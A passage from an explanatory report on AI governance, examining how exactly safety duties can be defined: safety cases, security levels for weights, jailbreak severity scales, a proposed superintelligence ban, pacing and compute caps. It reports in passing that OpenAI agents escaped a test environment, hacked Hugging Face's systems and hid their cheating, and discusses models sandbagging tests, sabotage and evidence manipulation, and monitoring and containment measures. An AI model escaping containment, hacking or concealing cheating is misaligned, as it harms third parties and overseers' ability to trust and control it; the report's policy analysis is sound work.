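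| Novel weapons | Well-resourced groups | The same, for harm on the scale of COVID-19 | The same measures to a higher standard; much stronger security for the weights |
| Possible sabotage by AI | The AI systems | They will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Limits on what AI can access; code review; monitoring; tests of ability and behaviour |
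| Automated AI research | State-backed users, the company's own staff and the AI systems | None of them is likely to cause catastrophe by using, altering or stealing the model, or, in the AI's case, by acting alone | All of these, to a higher standard, with controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass |

The new text is quite exact about the people and systems a developer must guard against. At the last threshold, the developer must also allow for the possibility that AI systems produced or manipulated the evidence in its argument. The text is much less exact about when the developer has met its duty. If a rule requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, a company that requires only one has plainly broken it, but a company required to make a "strong argument" can answer any criticism by saying its argument was strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, noting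 that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is, and hopes its recommendations will become more specific as knowledge improves.

The strong arguments are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them regardless of what its competitors do. It reasons that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic explains the change partly by the rigidity of lists, but the change also made the duty conditional. A company could avoid rigid lists and still keep the duty unconditional, for example by promising to publish a strong argument whatever its competitors do and leaving open how to make it.

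Some of Anthropic's own plans are easier to test. It intends to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers system. For automated research, it wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes (which pay outsiders to report flaws) combined. An assessor could check the first goal by running the same attacks against both systems, and the second by comparing what the two groups find, without deciding how much safety is enough. But attackers improve, so a system only as robust as the original may protect less each year.

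*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would bring back levels with prescribed safeguards and have the government write them. National laboratories, health agencies and intelligence agencies would have six months to set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to specify the safeguards required at each level. The proposal models these levels on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels.

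A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own protections. But the comparison with biosafety shows why Anthropic had trouble. A laboratory can rely on a list of controls for Ebola because the virus spreads in much the same way every year and scientists know which equipment stops it. AI models change every few months, and so do the methods for attacking and protecting them. The agencies could probably write useful levels for today's models in six months, but would have to keep revising them.

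### How a safety case works

The "strong argument" is close to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines. A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Its writers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test or document to support.

Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a template from the British AI Security Institute, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer identifies the ways in which a model could cause serious harm, derives proxy tasks from each, decides how to run the tests and connects the results to the main claim. A simplified case might look like this:

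| Step | Claim | Argument or evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk | It lacks the ability to cause serious harm in any of the ways considered | The developer missed a kind of attack |
| 2 | It cannot help a novice break into a company network | Anyone who can do this can also do certain easier tasks, and the model cannot do them | A model could be useful in a real attack and still fail the tasks |
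| 3 | It cannot do the easier tasks | It failed them with good tools and many attempts | Better prompts or more computing would have let it succeed |
| 4 | The results are reliable | Records of the tests, which other staff repeated | The model recognised the tests and did badly on purpose |

This structure requires the developer to commit to the reasoning in step 2, so a critic can accept the test results and still reject the case. If a developer publishes only a score, readers have to guess why it should reassure them.

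Small doubts about each step also add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. The other 19 per cent is the chance that at least one step fails, not the chance of a disaster, since a model can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is faulty. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole case, the assessor would need nearly 99 per cent confidence in each step.

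An argument from inability also works only until a model gains the ability. It was plausible for most models when the template appeared in November 2024, but by September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical cyber threshold. For such a model, a developer must instead argue that the safeguards work. This is harder because the argument has to cover every route by which an attacker might reach the ability and remain true as attackers adapt.

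*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. A regulator could then avoid naming measures that will soon be obsolete. It would still have to specify which harms a case must cover, how much remaining risk is acceptable and which changes to a model invalidate the case. Without those details, two developers could submit well-organised documents that support very different levels of safety.

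In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the methods of safety engineering transfer easily to advanced AI. Engineers first define the boundary between a system and its surroundings, then the conditions in which it will operate, and they usually concentrate on harm from its intended use. A general-purpose model has no single setting or intended use. It may also write and run software that its developer has never seen, and it is unclear whether that software is part of the system.

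Long concludes that applying these methods raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems behave. Arguing that a model is safe in general is the hardest case to make. A narrower case, such as one that specific vetted customers cannot use a model to build a known weapon, has a clearer scope and a defined list of users. A rule can therefore be more exact if it requires several narrow cases, but someone must then check that they don't leave out a serious danger.

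### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A developer usually writes a safety case for a finished model that it wants to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The duty would then apply while the model is still changing and can already take actions on the developer's computers.

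A news report in Chinese, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out what the guidelines require. The document must cover three subjects:

- training, including the search for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and for signs that it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test
- containment, meaning the security of the isolated environment in which the model works, with tamper-proof records of what it does there
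- monitoring, with a deadline for staff to respond to high-priority alerts

If staff miss the deadline, the training run must pause automatically. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw.

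These guidelines combine the three kinds of duty. The automatic pause is a prescribed measure, and it is exact once the company has set the deadline and defined a high-priority alert. The dissenting report and the vetoes are steps in a process, which an auditor with access to the records could confirm. The requirement that monitoring catch most known kinds of misbehaviour is a required result. A developer could test it by planting examples and counting how many the monitor finds, though the test would not cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

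Giving a reviewer a veto also does not specify what evidence should lead them to use it. Two chief scientists could follow the same procedure with the same document and reach opposite decisions. The dissenting report helps by giving them the best objections, but its author works for the same company.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability," which means that a more capable model may behave in ways its predecessor never did. The company is still introducing the guidelines internally and expects to revise them.

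### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, comes nearest to an exact scale for a safeguard. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer can probably stop, and describes each attacker by roughly how many people and how much time and money they have.

| Level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop | Approximate resources |
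|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

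Each of RAND's security levels is defined by a result, and RAND also suggests measures for reaching it, such as keeping model weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can read them. A drafter can therefore write "SL4" instead of "strong security" and give a company a target and a starting list of controls. Most terms in capability thresholds have no equivalent scale.

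Checking that a company meets a security level is much harder than naming the level. A realistic test of SL3 would need ten professionals for several months. A test of SL4 would need 100 people for a year and state powers that private testers lack, such as the ability to intercept communications. Even then, one failed attack would be weak evidence that the next would fail. In practice, an assessor would compare the company's controls with the suggested list, attack parts of the system, and then judge whether the whole system would withstand an attack.

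The meaning of a level can also change while its wording stays the same. If AI lets 10 people do what once took 100, a group with SL3 resources can mount an attack that used to require SL4 resources. The drafter therefore has to decide whether "SL4" refers to a fixed attacker budget or a fixed list of controls. A fixed budget would require stronger controls every year, which may be what the drafter wants, while a fixed list would provide less protection every year.

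Anthropic's policy shows that a precisely defined security level can become vague when a company adopts it. For novel weapons and automated research, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with" SL4, depending on which capable attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. In its own plan for novel weapons, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard that does not cover the state-controlled insiders an SL4 attacker might recruit.

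The RAND levels cover only theft. They do not show whether a legitimate customer can misuse the model or whether the model might misuse its own access. They no longer apply once a company publishes its model's weights.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for rating failures of the safeguards on a model's use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

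Anthropic had published a draft of a similar scale at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to write it. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic adds up scores for four features:

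- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it if they think the rubric understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. This settles in advance which way doubt can move the level, a choice that many capability thresholds leave open.

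Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale because it corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point tripled the danger, four points would multiply it by 3⁴, or 81. But a jailbreak that scores 4 for the ability it gives and 0 on the other three features has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might help an expert find one devastating flaw, while the second might give many amateurs a little help. The power to raise a score partly corrects for this but reintroduces judgement.

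The draft measures the added ability against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This moving baseline is sensible for a known flaw. But once several companies' models have the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in one of them scores lower, even though the danger to the public has risen.

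A severity scale also creates a duty only once someone attaches a required response to each level. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale could narrow the disputes about severity. A regulator could then require a developer to fix a level 4 jailbreak or restrict the model within 48 hours, and allow two weeks for level 3. The deadlines would be exact, but a developer that graded its own jailbreaks could gain 12 days by scoring a borderline case one point lower on a single feature.

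## Can a ban or a slowdown be written in exact terms?

A deadline for fixing a jailbreak still lets the developer build and sell models. In the second half of 2026, American politicians, AI company staff and researchers proposed stricter rules that would forbid some models or delay stronger ones. A developer may not be able to comply with such a rule by adding a safeguard, so it matters a great deal whether the wording covers its model or its work.

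### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it about three weeks later. It has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People who violate or try to evade these rules would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

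The summary defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is illegal. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields or kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The second covers a system that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

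The word "match" makes the ban wider than its title suggests, because the bill then covers "artificial general intelligence" as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning.

The summary also doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with. If the comparison is with an average adult, the leading models probably qualify already, since they outscore virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialties and complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If the comparison is with the best people in each field, they probably don't, since when models designed AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. A drafter could write "outperforms 90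 per cent of practising professionals in at least 15 of 20 listed occupations", but someone would then have to build and maintain 20 tests.

Nobody can test directly whether a model could disempower humanity. Assessors would have to infer it from proxies, such as simulated attacks, and decide how much evidence they need. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than overthrowing it, and a model that writes convincing lies about an election might count as doing so.

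### The precursor traits

The bill would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The magazine Reason reports that the text lists six such characteristics and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one.

| Trait | Evidence from current models | What the wording leaves open |
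|---|---|---|
| Able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development | Claude led about a quarter of this work at Anthropic in August 2026 | The whole process or part of it? How much faster is "greatly"? |
| Able to get around restrictions and hack into computers | OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems | Does a model count if its safeguards normally prevent this? |
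| Able to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out serious help with biological weapons | How much help, for whom, and compared with what? |
| Able to deceive humans | The models that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating | Does bluffing in a game count? |
| Able to modify its own functions | Coding agents can edit the software that connects them to their tools | Only the model's weights, or its tools and memory too? |

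Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether Anthropic's near-doubling of its rate of progress is a "great" acceleration, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

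The point about automation is disputable, because "automate the process" could mean the whole process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. The hacking trait is much harder to avoid. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack to find answers for an assignment. Since one trait is enough to make a model illegal, the models behind those agents would be illegal even if they couldn't automate any research.

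The weapons trait is easy to meet for a different reason. It concerns design, which people can do on a computer. AI clearly helped novices in the computer trial but not in the Active Site laboratory trial, so a model could have the trait even if it did not help a novice produce a weapon.

Someone could also break the law without building a model. A university that downloads a model's weights possesses the model, and a hospital that runs it for its staff deploys it. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so they could apply to a person who knew that a model might have one of the traits and used it anyway.

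The sponsors have reasons to define the ban broadly. If a law prohibited only finished superintelligence, regulators could act only once someone had built it, and by then it might be too late to control it. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Developers would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model to the public.

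These arguments support the pause better than the ban. A pause is meant to stop today's leading developers, and the department could write narrower definitions while it lasted. The ban on traits is harder to defend because it covers anyone who possesses such a system and carries prison sentences. However, according to the summary, the department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" from models, which implies that a developer could repair a model instead of destroying it. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting the risk but did not endorse the bill, and called for "a more measured approach".

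In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. This would avoid the problems with deception and weapons, but the bill would have to define "recursive self-improvement," which, according to Schlangen, appears once in the larger bill without a definition.

### What "pacing" means

Many people in the industry would rather slow AI down than ban it. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time MINT Research published *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The letter does not specify a pace, so its signatories could agree without deciding what a slowdown would involve.

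Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to calls for pacing AI development on the grounds that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into practice. As a result, he argues, opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. He also expects the speed of progress to alarm politicians eventually. If they have no careful method ready, they may simply shut down one or two laboratories.

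Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates make developers meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. He would combine all three in sequence.

A speed limit on AI progress would be hard to enforce without a dependable measure of that progress, and the dispute over Anthropic's doubling test shows that such a measure is still far off. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at the company had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

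Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed in a given jurisdiction. This is clearer, but someone still has to specify the level. They are members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and they offer four ways to do it:

- a temporary pause, under which companies might have to spend all their compute on running models for customers
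- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research
- a limit on risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month, which independent assessors would enforce

The last option is probably the least exact, although it looks the most exact, because assessors cannot tell a 1 per cent monthly risk from a 3 per cent one. Even a 1 per cent monthly risk adds up to about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would knowingly accept. Lifland and colleagues regard this option as the ideal system if governments could run it well, but warn that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

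Under the minimum shares, auditors would check that the company had published the code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions. They would not have to decide whether each project really concerned safety, which is difficult to define. A company would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities research in the safety share, because its competitors could read it. With 70 and 25 per cent committed, at most 5 per cent would remain for everything else.

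### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

Amodei argues that self-improvement ranges from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its successor without human involvement, and that a law has to draw a line somewhere between them. His speed limit would draw it with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

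Under the proposal, an auditor has to establish only when the model became available and whether anyone used it for the forbidden purpose, and doesn't need to define recursive self-improvement. The company can keep using older models for routine programming, so the rule disrupts ordinary work less than a ban on all AI research by AI would.

The length of the wait can be expressed as a gap in capability. Anthropic's models recently gained 43.6 points a year on the company's capabilities index. At that rate, a 14-day wait would leave researchers with a model less than 2 points behind the newest one, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave them 7 to 11 points behind.

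The phrase "significantly greater" leaves a loophole. If an agency defined it as a gain of 5 points over the previous model, a company could make three updates that each add 4 points and use each one immediately. Its research model would then be 12 points stronger without triggering a wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two AI Futures Project researchers, suggests instead that companies be allowed to use only AIs that are no more capable than those they had trained a given number of months earlier. This rule would require a reliable measure of capability, but companies could not avoid it by making small updates.

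A model may go through months of further training after its first run, so a company that counted the waiting period from an early version could finish most of it before the model was very capable. A drafter would also have to name the event that starts the period, such as the end of training for the exact version in use, and require the count to restart when a later change made the model significantly stronger.

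A company could also get around the rule by moving the work elsewhere. If it sells the new model to the public during the wait, a contractor could use the model for research and send back the results. Staff might also use a rival's newest model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) concludes that auditors would need to account for all of the company's compute and tell internal use from external use. The rule would also stop some harmless work. Researchers could not use a new model to find errors in a training program until the wait ended, even if it were the best tool for the task and the errors made the next model less safe.

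Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these measures would delay automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

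Amodei also described a six-week delay to one of Anthropic's large training runs. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run later with better methods. If regulators delay many training runs without slowing research, unused improvements accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once the runs begin.

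### Capping compute for capabilities research

A compute cap limits the research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make the explosion safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on stronger rules.

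Larsen and Dean give an invented example of a company before and after such a shift. In percentages of its total compute, it looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps to train models | 2 | 1 |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66** | **20** |
| Other work for customers | 19 | 51 |
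| Programs that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

To meet a 15 per cent cap, the company would have to move another 5 percentage points. If it had a million chips, the number used for capabilities would fall from 660,000 to 150,000. It would lose no chips and could earn more from customers, so a company with customers waiting would find the cap less painful than a pause.

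In the example, other research takes 4 of the company's 68 research points before the shift, or about 6 per cent. This share is realistic, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the same one for safety work at Anthropic in one week of July. After the shift, the share in the example rises to 37 per cent.

A cut of three-quarters in compute would not slow research by three-quarters, because progress also depends on the people and AI systems doing the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

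software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same and the capabilities share falls from 66 to 15 per cent, progress falls to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51 per cent of its former rate. If AI then made research labour about 3.4 times as productive, progress would return to its former rate. The cap would also leave less compute for the AI systems that do research, so the real slowdown could be larger than the formula gives.

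Growth in total compute would also weaken a percentage cap. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a company's total compute quadrupled every year, 15 per cent of it would equal 66 per cent of the original total after about 13 months. To hold capabilities compute steady, the cap would have to fall to 3.75 per cent after one year. A cap on the number of chips, adjusted for their power, would hold it steady automatically, but its effects on small and large companies would be very different from those of a percentage cap.

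### What counts as capabilities research

The cap is exact only if people agree on what counts toward it. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They list experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable AIs, and running models to support any of these. They admit that this category is hard to define precisely.

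*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction must still do so when companies reframe their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts must largely agree on how the definition classifies a given activity, even if they disagree about how much that activity helps capabilities.

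The simplest definition that passes all three counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it would leave no room for safety research and would also count selling access to models, which spreads both the models' benefits and public knowledge of what they can do. They exclude some work, including narrow kinds of safety research and product development, but suggest dropping those two exclusions if they prove too hard to judge.

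When in doubt, the proposal counts a project as capabilities research, so a project that might speed up AI is included even if it turns out not to. For example, training a large model to admit its mistakes could also make it a more reliable programmer, so a team doing this would probably have to compete with capabilities researchers for the 15 per cent. A cap written this way could slow some of the safety research that its supporters want to encourage.

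The definition also treats work that uses little compute as negligible. This spares auditors from arguing over thousands of tiny experiments, but it leaves out small experiments that can produce important ideas. The definition allows this because a company usually needs much more compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and the cap would cover that later work.

### Who checks the labels

Compute is easier to check than intentions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that in September Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three figures that the public should be able to follow. But outsiders can most easily verify chips and electricity, and an auditor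 who confirms that 10,000 chips ran for a week still has to find out what the chips were used for.

The website for the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), explains how this might work. The company would log every job, recording who ran it, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI systems and people would classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would verify the totals. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its compute allocation, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labelled as non-capabilities work.

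Each project's chance of being sampled is proportional to its compute. If a company mislabelled projects that used 10 per cent of its supposed non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). If the mislabelled projects used 2 per cent, the sample would miss them all about 55 per cent of the time. Sampling a mislabelled project helps only if the auditor can recognise from its code that it improves capabilities.

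Companies could also stay under the cap by running research on compute that the log does not cover, such as a partner's data centre, or by reporting busy chips as idle. They could also understate the power of their research chips, which would lower the reported research share without any change in the research itself. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research could be using 21 per cent.

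They recommend first making these reports part of each company's framework under California's SB 53, then moving them to a channel with greater liability, such as financial disclosures. The company's own definition of capabilities research would then have legal force, and the state could penalise the company for breaking its cap. As with other self-written rules, the company would be tempted to promise a higher cap or define the research more narrowly.

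### Compute limits by treaty

A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would limit the size of training runs, which avoids the need to classify most work. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and require countries to monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

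The two numbers support each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unmonitored cluster is unlikely to reach the limit. But 60 such clusters could reach it in a month if linked over the internet without losing efficiency.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes inspections to close this gap. The United States or China could inspect sites at random or ask to see one it suspected. An evader could disguise its internet traffic, but evidence at one site might expose the rest of the network. MIRI thinks such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret if inspections are combined with other methods. Nobody has tried the system against a government that wanted to cheat, and a country might refuse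 to let a rival into a military data centre.

A company gains little by relabelling a training run under this treaty, because safety and capabilities experiments count against the same compute allowance. But it could still get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that the initial training run accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and training after the initial run. By the formula for estimating compute, training a model with 15 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens written by a much stronger existing model would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just inside the treaty's limit. The draft therefore also restricts research that could make dangerous AI cheaper to build, and officials would have to judge the content of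 research to decide what is restricted.

A limit on size also restricts useful models. Forethought, a research organisation, makes this objection to plans for an international AI project that would control all frontier development, which is often defined by a compute threshold. It argues that such plans would restrict beneficial abilities along with dangerous ones, and that some of the beneficial ones, such as better forecasting, could help people manage the risks of AI.

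Exemptions could reduce the damage. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes compute caps and strict legal liability, with milder treatment for AI that is "weak" or "narrow". Weak systems perform below human experts at their intended tasks, and narrow ones are specifically designed and trained for a fixed and limited range of tasks. A system that only reads cancer scans would easily qualify as narrow. A programming model that could also train other models would be much harder to classify, and its developer would have a strong incentive to call programming a single task.

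## Which is harder, writing the rules or building institutions to apply them?

A developer that calls programming a single narrow task will keep its exemption unless someone has the authority to overrule it. A better definition of "narrow" would leave less room for argument, but a regulator could also decide case by case. Some people want clearer thresholds and better tests before anyone enforces them. Others think rough rules would be enough if somebody could enforce them, or that only an enforcer can write good rules. A few would build policy around something other than thresholds.

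### The case for measuring first

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026 with no named issuer, argues that "nothing else works" without an agreed scale of hazards and safeguards. Regulators would not know what to require, examiners would not know what to enforce, and courts would find it harder to decide who is liable.

Giving a bad test legal force can make it more harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and 98 per cent of the dangerous ones and 90 per cent of the harmless ones pass a virology exam. A regulator that blocked every model that passed would block about 92 models, including 72 harmless ones. A company that ran the exam voluntarily could weigh the result against other evidence, but an agency bound by a pass mark in a statute would have to ignore that evidence.

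Anthropic's experience supports this view. The company had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act. Instead, the evidence was ambiguous because, as Anthropic admits, the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". If a developer with full access to its own model could not tell whether the model was dangerous, an inspector would have the same difficulty.

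This argument is less persuasive for duties that don't depend on how dangerous a model is. An inspector can check whether a company reported an incident within 15 days without a virology test. The American proposal also relies on institutions to supply the missing standards, since government agencies would write the scale.

### The case for enforcement first

In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI wrote to US Senate leaders asking for a law under which the government would set binding safety standards and require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Senator Maria Cantwell made similar demands in October, when states, companies and the White House were pursuing separate efforts, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines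 six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the control of AI. One concerns the definition of harms and acceptable risks, and most of the others concern powers and duties, including access to models, independent verification of safety claims, incident reporting and the power to stop a model. This count slightly overstates how much of the problem is institutional, because a duty to provide safety evidence before release also requires someone to specify what evidence is needed.

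The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, found that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight. The institute also signed the letter to the Senate, so its finding is not neutral, but the companies' own policies show how much they depend on what competitors do.

### How competition weakens promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped policy language implying that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. It gave three reasons: its tests had not produced a clear public case for action, American politics had turned against regulation, and the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place. For example, RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably take help from national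 security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safeguard levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. A perfect test would have solved only the first problem, unclear evidence.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the underlying collective-action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer. Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable models, but A's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attackers and B's stop 50 per cent. Attackers who know this will use B's model, so half of them will still succeed even if A spends a year raising its figure to 99 per cent.

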